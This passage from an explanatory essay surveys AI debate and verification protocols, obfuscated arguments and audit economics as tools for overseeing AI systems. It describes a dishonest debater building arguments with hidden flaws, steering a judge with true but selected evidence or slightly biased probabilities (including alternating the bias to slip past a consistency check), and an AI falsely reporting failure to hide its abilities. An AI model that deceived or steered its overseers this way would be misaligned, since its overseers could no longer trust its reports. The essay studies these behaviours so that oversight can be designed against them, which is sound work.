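If the true answer is 0, Alice can fill in every gate correctly, and Bob has no error to point to. If the true answer is 1 and she still writes 0 at the end, at least one gate must be wrong, because a circuit with every gate filled in correctly would end in 1. Bob then names a wrong gate. So log₂(s) + 3 bits are always enough. For a million gates, log₂(s) is about 20, which gives the 23 bits mentioned earlier, and a billion gates would take only 33.

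Twenty of the 23 bits only identify which gate to test, and the judge tests only that gate. If testing a gate meant running an experiment, the judge would need one experiment whether there were a million gates or a billion.

These rules are also very strict on Alice, who loses if any gate is wrong, even one that doesn't affect the answer. They effectively apply "all must hold" to every step, even in an argument that only needs a majority. An honest AI that got one step in a thousand wrong would lose almost every debate about a million-step computation, even if its conclusion was right.

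If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, or about 20 for an input of a million bits. A judge who reads ℓ bits has one choice of first bit, at most two for the second (depending on the value of the first), at most four for the third, and so on. Across all possible debates, the judge can therefore reach fewer than 2^ℓ positions, and these must include all n bits of the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that when a capable opponent is choosing where to look, randomizing the choice of bits would save at most about three of these reads, even if the judge could be wrong a third of the time.

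Their main theorem connects this count to the 2018 result. The questions that a debate can settle with a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of fixed advice for each input length. To show that any debate with a polynomial-time judge can be settled with this little reading, they have Alice write out every step the judge would have taken to work through the transcript, and Bob point to a mistake in it. If the judge's reasoning would have taken n³ steps, the judge now reads 3 log₂(n) + 3 bits. In the other direction, a judge who reads so few bits can reach only a polynomial number of positions in the transcript, so the debaters can leave out the rest, and a table of the judge's possible moves serves as the advice.

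The proof assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob always finds the wrong gate. It also assumes that everyone knows the circuit and that the judge tests a gate without error. Neither holds when a human judge weighs the evidence in a report. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters, judges whose reasoning the debaters can't inspect, and judgments about human values as open problems. They also leave open whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts. Later experiments with judges bear on this question.

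### Doubly-efficient debate

Assuming unlimited debaters could hide a serious problem, because a theorem might prove that honesty wins only for a debater who can search through every possible solution. In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the honest debater to realistic resources. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater may use only about T log T, while the dishonest debater still has unlimited computing power. The number of questions the judge asks the oracle must not grow with T.

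Cross-examination achieves this when the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Bob only has to rerun the T steps to find the first one Alice got wrong, and the judge can test that step with a fixed number of questions to the oracle, however long the argument is. The 2018 protocol needed an honest debater with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments it required could grow polynomially with T.

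Debate uses two debaters because of the oracle. Some famous theorems in complexity theory show how a single powerful prover can convince a weak judge, but they fail when the computation includes calls to a black box, such as a person's opinion. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that it may be unrealistic to assume, as debate does, two equally able models, one of them truthful. It recovers proofs with a single prover in two special cases. In one, the result must stay the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong, as the result of a survey with a wide majority might. In the other, the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial, which seems a poor description of human judgment.

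In doubly-efficient debate, people answer the judge's questions only during training. Once the system is in use, users accept Alice's answer as long as Bob raises no objection. The few human checks in each training debate are therefore supposed to teach both models behavior that persists after the checks stop. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it shows that a good honest strategy exists but not that training will find it.

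The result also covers only arguments that people could have checked step by step, given enough time. An argument is obfuscated when an honest debater can't locate its flaw with reasonable effort. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and Li and colleagues address this problem for conclusions that a few false sub-claims can't easily flip, which theorists measure with fractional block sensitivity.

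### Noisy human judgment

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a second protocol for the noisier oracle, whose answers are each drawn from a population and are yes with some probability.

In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice goes through the published studies and leaves out those with clear methodological flaws. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of opinion, so for each study she states the probability that a person would see one. She and Bob then generate a random number together and use it with her probability to decide whether the debate treats the study as flawed. Each contributes part of the number through copies that can't see the other's part, so neither can steer the result. If Alice says 75% and Bob thinks she is wrong, he can stop the debate, and the judge then asks a sample of people whether they see a flaw.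 Alice wins if close enough to 75% of them do, and Bob wins otherwise.

Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long argument, so the theorem limits how sensitive the conclusion can be to them. The computation is K-Lipschitz if changing each answer's probability by at most some small amount changes the probability of the final answer by less than K times that amount. Averaging many people's answers meets this condition with a small K, but checking whether the number of yes answers is odd or even does not, because changing a single answer flips the result.

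K depends heavily on the aggregator. In the survey of 99 papers, suppose people agree completely about each paper. If 66 papers support the conclusion, K is about 3, because many judgments would have to change before the majority disappeared. If 50 support it, K is about 50, because the small chances of error on those 50 papers add up. An argument with T noisy steps that must all hold has a K of about T. The number of questions for the judge grows with K², so the protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of T. It therefore doesn't save work on a long proof in which every step depends on fuzzy human judgment.

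Even in the best cases, the constants are enormous. The judge has to ask 192 × d² × ln(100) people, where d is 150 × K. For K = 1, this is about 20 million people for one disputed step. The judge needs so many because Alice loses if the result differs from her stated probability by 1/600 or more. In the caffeine example, between 74.83% and 75.17% of the sample would have to agree with her. An ordinary poll would need about 350,000 people for that precision at 95% confidence, so a tighter proof alone would not make the number practical.

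The debaters have to do even more work. In an argument with 1,000 steps, Alice has to simulate about 50 million human answers for each step, or 50 billion in total. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the honest debater will win 60% of the time. Raising that to 95% by majority vote would take about 65 debates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a version of this theorem in Lean, with somewhat different constants, so there is little reason to doubt the mathematics. The theorem is useful because it shows that the amount of human judgment need not grow with the length of the argument. The protocol would need far looser tolerances to work with a realistic number of human judgments. It also treats the majority opinion as the truth, so it can't correct a mistake that the whole population shares.

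### Winning truthfully while steering the judge

All of these results concern whether the judge reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider what else the judge may come to believe. In their example, two AIs debate whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater who correctly argues that it is unsafe also tries to make the judge blame neglected maintenance, by choosing evidence of danger that hints at this cause. Even if every claim is true and the verdict is correct, the judge also forms an opinion about the cause of the danger, which the AIs did not debate.

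They analyse a narrower version of this using the noisy protocol. Alice knows a hidden fact, such as whether maintenance was neglected. If it was, she raises every probability she reports by a tiny amount, and if it wasn't, she lowers them all by the same amount. For K = 1, an honest Bob challenges only when her figure differs from his by at least 1/300. A bias below 1/2,400 is too small for him to notice, and it changes Alice's chance of winning by at most about 1.3 percentage points. However, the amount the debate reveals about the hidden fact grows with the number of rounds and the square of the bias.

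This leak is very slow. If each question divides people about evenly, 400 rounds at the largest safe bias would reveal roughly 0.0002 bits about the hidden fact, and settling it takes one full bit. The judge would need millions of rounds to learn much. For reports of a realistic length, the bridge example is more worrying than the theorem. If two pieces of evidence prove equally well that the bridge is unsafe, a debater can convey a full bit by choosing between them, without misreporting anything. Barnes and colleagues had seen human debaters do something similar by choosing a misleading framework and filling it with true claims, though those debaters were defending wrong answers.

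Holland and colleagues propose a consistency check as a partial remedy. Bob can also challenge Alice by claiming that her recent figures have all drifted in the same direction. The judge then compares her last W figures with samples of human opinion and averages the differences. Honest errors tend to cancel out in the average, which leaves any steady bias visible. The smallest bias that the check reliably catches shrinks with the square root of W. A debater whose bias is larger than this wins at most one time in 150, while an unbiased debater with a true case still wins at least 60% of the time.

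For K = 1, the check must cover at least 256 rounds to catch any of the biases that previously escaped Bob, and 1,024 rounds to halve the largest bias that still escapes him. If each round needed as large a sample as a disputed step does in the original protocol, 256 rounds would require about five billion human judgments.

Alice could also avoid the check by raising her figures in odd rounds and lowering them in even ones. Her changes would average close to zero, but anyone who knew the pattern could still read the signal. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied, not to rule out hidden information in the transcript. The check also doesn't help with the bridge, where every figure the debater reports could be exactly right. To notice that steering, the judge would have to find out which true evidence the debater left out, and checking the claims in the transcript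 can't reveal that.

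## Proofs about flaws that nobody can locate

When OpenAI's researchers tested debate on physics puzzles, the assumption that an honest debater can find the error often failed. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate, even when both sides knew the conclusion was wrong. It calls this kind of argument an obfuscated argument.

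### How to hide a flaw from everyone

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Suppose Alice still claims that the number is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, so she splits that range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. Bob knows that one claim is false, but he can't tell which without knowing roughly where the factor is. He guesses, Alice splits that half again, and after about a thousand rounds only one number is left. The judge divides RSA-2048 by it and almost certainly gets a remainder, so Alice wins. Bob's chance of guessing right every time is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰. In the earlier prime-counting example, he won because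 he always knew which half was wrong.

Bob could reply that the test proves one of Alice's claims is false. But Alice can then say that his proof that the test works also has a mistake somewhere, and that she doesn't know where. Every step the judge checks in Bob's proof will be right, and so will nearly every step in Alice's argument. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because Bob might persuade the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor. They found no such difference in the physics arguments.

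In formal logic, a debater can build an obfuscated argument for any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that seems to have a 50% chance of being true. She claims that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is wrong, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. To defend A, she picks another uncertain statement B. She claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. If A is false, exactly one of these claims is wrong, and if A is true, neither is. She can defend "A implies F" likewise. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. Finding it requires settling questions that neither debater can answer.

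For the physics puzzles, the dishonest debater chose sub-claims that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. Barnes and Christiano drew the resulting trees of claims for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws without looking at every claim, though nobody had systematically asked other experts to try.

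The honest arguments were also hard to judge. Two of them already had about 30 claims each when less than half of the tree was filled in. The largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which was probably too much to expect.

An expert can also know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing where the argument for it fails. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense that an approach is bad but be unable to explain that judgment in steps a layperson can check.

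Doubly-efficient debate requires writing out the whole argument in small steps beforehand, which would solve the problem for arguments that are short enough. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the version a human can check may be far too long for an AI to produce, even if the AI's own reasoning was short.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if following it down at random would turn up any flaw it had. An argument meets this condition if it is small, or if it would still be correct unless it had many flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't rest on such arguments.

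### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* no longer requires Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and in combination. Alice then picks a sub-claim where she thinks his estimate is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this process with the chosen sub-claim until the last round, when a human judges whether the final claim is true. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she has the direction right, and loses points if she has it wrong. Earlier rounds have no human answer, so the rules compare Bob's estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its sub-claims imply.

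In the RSA example, Bob can say that exactly one part of the range contains a factor, and that each part is equally likely to contain it. If Alice picks the lower part, she has to say whether 50% is too high or too low. She doesn't know, so on average she gains nothing. Her obfuscated argument no longer helps her, because she now has to find the flaw in Bob's estimates.

A dishonest Bob could use the same trick against a true argument. Suppose Alice correctly defends a conclusion with 99 sub-claims that must all hold. Bob says the conclusion is false because exactly one sub-claim is false, and he gives each sub-claim a 1 in 99 chance of being the false one. His estimates are consistent, and each is off by only about one percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing by challenging any one of them.

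So an honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable. Suppose someone gets each sub-claim wrong with probability at most ε, and the errors can be correlated in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, they then get the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε. If the argument has 99 sub-claims that must all hold, ρ is 99. If two thirds of a large set of papers support a conclusion and a majority is enough, ρ is only 4, because Bob can't overturn the majority without doubting a quarter of the supporting papers.

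An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the definition above.

Bob can beat a false argument whether or not it is stable. If Alice's argument is unstable, she loses on average even if it is true. The protocol therefore rejects some true arguments, but Alice needs to find only one stable argument for a conclusion.

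The guarantee against false arguments is an average over many questions, so a judge can't rely on it for any particular one. It also assumes that Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob then finds a good response (a Stackelberg equilibrium). With ρ = 4 and three levels of sub-claims, the theorem guarantees that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly if each debater scores within about 1/25,600 of a point of the best possible result. All but about 1 in 25,600 questions must also have stable arguments, and the same proportion must have arguments whose every sub-claim she can answer. Real training is unlikely to meet these conditions.

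Bob's task could also be impractical. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each split. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99. To show that a suitable Bob exists, the proof repeatedly corrects his estimates wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Nobody could run this procedure, because it needs the true answers. The paper suggests training Bob more often than Alice and hoping that he finds a good strategy.

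### Fractional block sensitivity

Li, Xun and Chen then worked with Brown-Cohen on a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to estimate anything. It applies to the same stable arguments, but uses a weighted random draw to choose what to check.

Alice again splits a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Li and colleagues call a set of sub-claims a sensitive block if reversing all of Alice's answers in the set would reverse her conclusion. If her conclusion is false, the sub-claims she got wrong form a sensitive block, because correcting those answers would give the right conclusion. The judge doesn't know which block this is, so the judge has to draw sub-claims in a way that has a good chance of picking one from any sensitive block.

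To find one, we give each sub-claim i a nonnegative weight tᵢ so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. We choose the weights with the smallest total, ρ, and check sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. Whichever block contains Alice's errors, the check hits one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

Finding these weights is a linear program, which minimises or maximises a sum under constraints that are also sums. Li and colleagues start from its dual, a companion program that gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, such that the blocks containing any one sub-claim have a total weight of at most 1. The largest total weight that all the blocks can have is the fractional block sensitivity, the same ρ as in the definition of stability. Alice can best hide her errors by picking a block with probability proportional to its weight at this maximum, so that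 each sub-claim has at most a 1/ρ chance of being wrong. A standard theorem shows that the two programs have the same optimum, so no way of choosing a single check can guarantee a better than 1/ρ chance of finding an error.

The conclusion of the earlier study of a training scheme holds only if the data are genuine, the code is right, and most of 99 papers support the statistical model. Alice says that 66 do. Fake data or wrong code alone would overturn the conclusion, so the claims about data and code each get a weight of 1. Overturning the majority would take 17 false claims about papers, so each of the 66 claims gets a weight of 1/17. The total weight is 1 + 1 + 66/17, or about 5.9.

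The judge should therefore check the data 17% of the time, the code 17% of the time, and one of the 66 papers the rest of the time. Whichever part is false, a single check has at least a 17% chance of finding an error. A judge who picked uniformly from all 101 sub-claims would check the data less than 1% of the time. The other 33 papers need no checks, since mistakes about them can't help Alice.

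Li and colleagues consider a majority vote on its own, where Alice says that two thirds of the papers agree. If there is no majority, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she says agree. A random check among those therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a false claim. If all n sub-claims must hold, a single false one is enough to ruin the conclusion, so a random check is only guaranteed a 1/n chance of finding an error. A claimed majority of 50 papers out of 99 isn't much better, at 1/50.

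### The protocol and its cost

An argument can have several levels, so the protocol repeats the draw at each one. Before starting, everyone agrees on the aggregator, the highest permitted ρ and the number of levels d.

1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and states whether each is true. If the aggregator doesn't turn her answers into the conclusion she claimed, she loses.
2. Bob solves the linear program. If the fractional block sensitivity is higher than the limit, Alice loses.
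3. Bob draws one sub-claim using the weights, and the debate moves to that sub-claim.
4. After d levels, a human judges the final claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the human's.

Breaking the rules only makes Alice lose sooner, so the proof can assume she keeps to them. If her main conclusion is false, her wrong answers at the first level form a sensitive block, and Bob's draw lands in that block with probability at least 1/ρ. When it does, the debate moves to a sub-claim that Alice also has wrong, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After d levels, the human is looking at a wrong answer with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ.

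With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single run has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false conclusion. This might deter lying if the penalty were high enough. Catching a false conclusion with 95% probability takes 191 runs, each with one human check at the end. That is far fewer checks than the 970,299 leaves in the earlier tree, which splits 99 ways at each level.

The table shows how quickly it disappears when the votes are closer. Each row assumes that every claim in a three-level tree depends on its sub-claims in the same way.

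| Aggregator and Alice's answers | ρ | Chance of following an error down one level | Runs for a 95% chance of catching a false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most must hold, all said to be true | 2 | 50% | 23 |
| Most must hold, 75% said to be true | 3 | 33% | 80 |
| Most must hold, two thirds said to be true | 4 | 25% | 191 |
| Most must hold, 60% said to be true | 6 | 17% | 646 |
| Most must hold, 55% said to be true | 11 | 9% | 3,986 |
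| Most must hold, 51% said to be true | 51 | 2% | about 397,000 |
| All of 99 must hold | 99 | 1% | about 2.9 million |

In the last row, checking every leaf once would take fewer checks. Even 191 checks would take people about 51 hours at 16 minutes each, the time Hard2Verify annotators needed for a step of an olympiad solution.

Limiting ρ isn't enough without also limiting the number of levels. Alice's RSA argument splits each claim into only two parts that must both hold, so its ρ is 2. But it has about a thousand levels, so the chance of catching her is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

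Bob needs to know only the structure of the argument, not its subject, so obfuscation doesn't work against him. An ordinary computer program could take his place when the aggregator is simple, such as a majority. The guarantee also covers each individual question. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than in prover-estimator debate, where Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

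However, the proof assumes that the human is always right. If 1% of the human's answers were wrong, an honest Alice would survive all 191 runs only 15% of the time. The judge would instead have to tolerate some failures and distinguish a failure rate of 1%, for a true conclusion, from one of at least 2.5%, for a false one. Doing so with 95% reliability would take roughly 800 runs. This matters because Li and colleagues intend the protocol for arguments based on fuzzy human judgment.

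### Why no other protocol does much better

Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, even a cleverer protocol couldn't use far fewer checks. Their result holds even if the judge and an honest Bob work together, see the entire tree, and choose each check in light of the earlier ones. If the fractional block sensitivity is at least ρ at every split, reaching the right verdict with probability 1 − δ takes at least (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ checks. For ρ = 4, three levels and a 95% chance of being right, the minimum is 58, so the 191 runs are within a factor of about three of the best possible result.

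In the proof, Alice chooses her wrong answers at random at every level, using the block weights that describe how to hide errors. Each leaf then has at most a 1 in 64 chance of being wrong, so ten checks have at most a 10 in 64 chance of finding an error. If they all miss, the judge has seen exactly what they would have seen with a true argument.

This bound treats human judgment as a black box, so the only way to learn what a human would say about a claim is to ask. Every leaf is a different question, and the answer to one doesn't help predict the answer to another. Real judgments are more predictable. Someone who rejects a study because its sample was too small will probably reject a similar study for the same reason, so a few answers may reveal many others. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could open the box completely, which would be like reading the code that implements human judgment.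 They leave open whether a weaker assumption would allow a better protocol.

The bound also counts Bob's checks together with the judge's. If Bob can predict what a human would say, he can do most of the checks himself and bring the judge only a claim he expects to fail. The judge could then make far fewer than 58 checks, but would have to rely on Bob's predictions to know that Bob hadn't missed anything.

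### Doing without an opponent

If Bob needs so little skill, the judge might not need him at all. *How to Avoid Debate* has the judge deal with a single AI, which may be lying. Suppose a computation asks an oracle many questions. The computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the cheapest protocol works like this:

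1. Alice runs the computation and records every question and answer. She sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which prevents her from changing it later.
2. She gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation, using the answers in this record, produces her conclusion.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. Alice reveals them, and the judge asks the oracle the same questions.

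If at most a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the conclusion is still right. If more are wrong, the chance that the checks find none of them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. For ε = 5%, the judge needs 40 checks, whether the record has a thousand entries or a million. Another 20 checks would bring that chance below 5%.

An AI that could break the cryptography could still cheat. *How to Avoid Debate* also describes a version that is secure against an AI with unlimited computing power, but that version needs more checks when later questions depend on earlier answers.

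This kind of robustness is harder to achieve than low fractional block sensitivity because it has to hold for every input. A majority vote doesn't qualify if some inputs could lead to a close result. The checks are also uniform, while Li and colleagues concentrate theirs on the answers that could matter. In their three-level example with two thirds in favour, Alice can overturn the conclusion by lying on 1 in 216 leaves. A 95% chance of catching her would take 646 uniform draws, compared with 191 concentrated ones. The judge also needs a full description of the computation in advance, so the method can't cover a task that people don't know how to break into steps.

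The other protocol in *How to Avoid Debate* needs only one oracle query, but the oracle's answers must follow a polynomial of low degree. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. Alice encodes all her questions in one polynomial and all her answers in another. If any answer is wrong, her answer polynomial differs from the correct one almost everywhere, so a check at a random point will almost certainly reveal the error.

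That random point usually lies between the questions Alice asked, and the oracle has to answer there. Mathematicians can extend a database to such points, but nobody can ask a person a question that lies mathematically between two others.

### Why some condition is necessary

Every single-AI protocol needs something like these restrictions. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) consider a random oracle, whose answers are random and unrelated to each other. They prove that for some computations of t steps, no single AI can convince a judge who reliably rejects false claims and makes substantially fewer than t oracle queries. This holds even if the AI and the judge can exchange many messages, and even if the AI has limited computing power.

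Suppose the conclusion depends on whether the number of yes answers among 1,000 is odd or even, and the judge makes ten checks. If one randomly chosen answer is reversed, the true conclusion changes, but the judge has only a 1% chance of checking that answer. A dishonest Alice can then give exactly the argument that an honest Alice would have given before the reversal. A judge who accepts the honest argument will almost always accept the false one too.

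Robust computations avoid this problem because reversing one answer doesn't change the conclusion. A low-degree oracle avoids it because nobody can change one answer without changing almost all of them. Debate avoids it if Bob knows all 1,000 answers and can point to the wrong one, but then the judge again relies on Bob to find the error.

### Can important arguments be made robust?

*How to Avoid Debate* argues that robustness is natural where human judgment is involved, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that would change if a few of their answers did has little value. The paper suggests making arguments more robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

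Taking a majority vote of several experts on each step can help a great deal with honest mistakes. Suppose each expert has a 1% chance of misjudging any step of a 400-step proof. If the experts make their mistakes independently, using three per step instead of one raises the chance that all 400 judgments are right from under 2% to about 89%. The improvement could be much smaller if all three share a misconception, or if the judge asks one expert the same question in three different ways.

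But this kind of redundancy doesn't make a dishonest argument easier to catch. The proof still depends on every step. Alice now has to report 1,200 expert opinions instead of 400, and she can get one false step accepted by misreporting only two of them. A random check therefore has a 1 in 600 chance of finding a lie, down from 1 in 400 without the extra experts.

Several separate proofs of the same theorem don't help either. If Alice gives five proofs of 400 steps each and at least three must be valid, she can put one false step in each of three proofs. Checking one random step then has a 3 in 2,000 chance of finding a false one, or about 1 in 667.

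Theorists know how to rewrite a purely formal proof so that any error shows up in many places, which lets a few random checks find it. But as Barbara and colleagues recount, earlier work showed that no such rewriting exists in general when the steps depend on a random oracle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends a simpler option for mathematics, in which Alice could write the mathematical parts in Lean and use debate for the rest.

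Arguments about the world can sometimes avoid long chains. Suppose Alice replaces her 400-step argument with five separate four-step arguments, and the conclusion holds if any three of them work. If the conclusion is false, at least 3 of the 20 steps are false, so checking a random step finds a false one at least 15% of the time. If all five arguments rely on the same dataset, the dataset's reliability becomes one more claim that must hold, and the guaranteed chance drops to about 13%.

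Whether important arguments usually have short, separate alternatives like these is an empirical question. Barnes and Christiano were pessimistic, based on their experience with human debates rather than on measurements. One open problem listed in *How to Avoid Debate* is finding out which realistic oversight tasks are robust, and none of these protocols comes with a test on real arguments.

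## The economics of audits and penalties

A single run of the debate protocol with three levels and ρ = 4 may catch a false conclusion only 1 time in 64. That is little help to a judge who needs to know whether a particular conclusion is true. But an AI that knows about the check, and stands to lose enough if it is caught, may decide that lying isn't worth the risk. Economists have studied this kind of decision for more than fifty years, mostly in criminals, borrowers and taxpayers.

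### The deterrence condition

Let p now be the chance that an audit catches a lie, V the AI's gain from an undetected lie, and L its loss from a detected one, both compared with telling the truth. A lie brings in V with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p, so its average value is (1 − p)V − pL. The AI has nothing to gain from lying if this is zero or less, which rearranges to

p(V + L) ≥ V.

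The loss must therefore be at least (1 − p)/p times the gain, which is 63 times at p = 1/64. If the AI keeps its gain even after the audit, perhaps because someone has already acted on the report, the condition becomes pL ≥ V and the loss must be at least 64 times the gain.

Five random checks on a report of 40 claims catch a single false claim one time in eight, so to deter the AI from lying, the penalty for being caught must be at least seven times the gain, V, from an undetected lie. If the AI tells two such lies, the chance of catching at least one rises to 24% and the required penalty falls to 6.4V, so a penalty that deters one lie also deters two.

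Deterring lies can take far fewer checks than catching them. If the largest available penalty is nine times what a liar gains from an undetected lie, deterrence requires a 10% chance of catching the lie. The debate protocol reaches that chance in seven runs, but it needs 191 runs to catch a false conclusion with 95% probability.

A pass is still weak evidence on its own. In the 40-claim example, five clean checks left the judge only 57% confident. If the threat of a penalty cuts the share of bad reports from half to 5%, the same checks raise the judge's confidence only from 95% to 96%, and the initial 95% depends on the judge believing that the threat works.

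### Probability and severity

In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. He divides society's loss into the harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of the punishments. Fines cost society almost nothing because one person's payment is another's income, whereas prison burdens both the prisoner and the taxpayer.

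If offenders care only about the average outcome, their decision depends on the probability of conviction multiplied by the punishment. Halving the probability and doubling the punishment leaves the number of offences unchanged but saves money on police and courts. By this logic, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous punishment.

That conclusion depends on attitudes to risk. A 10% chance of a £100 fine and a 1% chance of a £1,000 fine cost the same on average. People who dislike risk fear the second more, so rare, severe punishments work even better on them. If offenders like risk, the first deters them more, and the cheapest policy keeps the probability of punishment well above zero. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States, where the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of the punishment. He infers that offenders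 like risk, though they might instead give little thought to small probabilities.

He also notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. In that case raising L lowers p, so an overseer can't set the two independently. For example, a reviewer who has to fail an entire research project over one doubtful footnote may well accept the footnote.

### Which reports to audit

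In Townsend (1979), *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, a borrower has a project whose return only the borrower can see. The lender can learn the return only through a costly audit. They agree beforehand how much the borrower will pay and which outcomes will lead to an audit.

The best fixed rule looks like an ordinary loan. The borrower pays a set amount, and an audit takes place only when the borrower says the return is too low to cover it, as in a bankruptcy. The payment has to be the same for every unaudited return, because otherwise the borrower would claim whichever one required the smallest payment.

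If an AI is rewarded more for claiming to have proved a theorem than for admitting that it failed, the judge can concentrate audits on claims of success. This requires knowing which kind of false report the AI has an incentive to make. An AI that was hiding its abilities could falsely report failure, so a cautious judge might audit at least a few reports of every kind.

Townsend then found that random audits can beat his own fixed rule. Suppose a project returns £150 if it succeeds and £60 if it fails. The borrower owes £100 after a success and £50 after a failure, so a failed project leaves £10 to pay for an audit. A successful borrower who claims to have failed keeps £100 instead of £50, unless the lender audits and takes everything. Lying therefore gains the borrower £50 without an audit and loses £50 with one, so auditing half of the reported failures is enough to remove the incentive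 to lie. Auditing all of them would double the cost without making borrowers any more honest. Even fewer audits would be enough if the borrower disliked risk.

In models of income tax, random audits are optimal under very general conditions, and it also helps to reward taxpayers when an audit shows that they told the truth. A reward of R changes the deterrence condition to p(V + L + R) ≥ V, because a liar gives up the chance of receiving it. The tax authority can fund the reward by charging everyone slightly more, which only honest taxpayers get back on average. If the penalty L can't exceed 9V, adding a reward of 10V halves the necessary audit rate from 10% to 5%. In AI training, the reward is just a number, so it doesn't need funding.

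An overseer can also reduce the gain from lying. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies how someone should divide a good among n applicants when they can audit only k of them. The best rule is to randomly audit applicants who claim more than a cutoff and to adjust what applicants receive to help keep them honest. Similarly, a judge might give less credit for a bold claim that they are unlikely to be able to check.

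### Checking one aspect of a case

These models all rely on a penalty, but in Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, the speaker risks only rejection. The speaker wants the listener to accept a request, and whether the request is justified depends on two aspects that only the speaker knows. The listener can check at most one of them. The listener announces a rule for what to check and when to accept, aiming to make as few mistakes as possible.

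Suppose an AI's conclusion is justified only if its data are genuine and its code is right, and a judge can check only one of the two. When both are good, let a be the probability that the judge checks the data and accepts, and b the probability that the judge checks the code and accepts. Otherwise, the judge rejects. An AI with good data and bad code can submit the same report, and the judge will accept it with probability at least a. If the code is good and the data are bad, the judge will accept the report with probability at least b. The judge wrongly rejects the good report with probability 1 − a − b, so the three error probabilities add up to at least 1, whatever rule the judge uses. Accepting some reports unchecked makes the total larger.

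If the data and the code are each good half the time, independently, a judge who can check only one of them errs in at least 25% of cases. Rejecting every report unread also gives a 25% error rate, since only a quarter of the reports are justified. If the data and the code are each good 90% of the time, one check reduces the error rate to 9%, from 19% for a judge who accepts every report.

The result is very different when either aspect is enough, as when two independent experiments each support the same conclusion. The judge can ask the AI which experiment is sound and check that one, and never makes a mistake. So who should choose what to check depends on how the aspects combine. The AI making the claim can choose when one good piece of evidence is enough, but when everything must hold, it would point to whatever was sound, so the judge needs an opponent to point to the flaw.

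### Inspection games and the commitment problem

An inspection game has an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee with a reason to break the rules. Von Stengel (2014) lists applications from arms control to fare evasion. Suppose an audit costs the judge £100, an undetected lie costs the judge £1,000, and the AI loses nine times as much from a detected lie as it gains from an undetected one.

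An audit costs £100, so the judge would not audit an AI it expected to be honest. But if the judge never audited, the AI would lie, and if the AI always lied, the judge would always audit and the AI would stop lying. In the only equilibrium, both act at random. The judge audits 10% of reports, so the AI neither gains nor loses on average by lying. The AI lies in 10% of reports, so an audit saves the judge as much on average as it costs.

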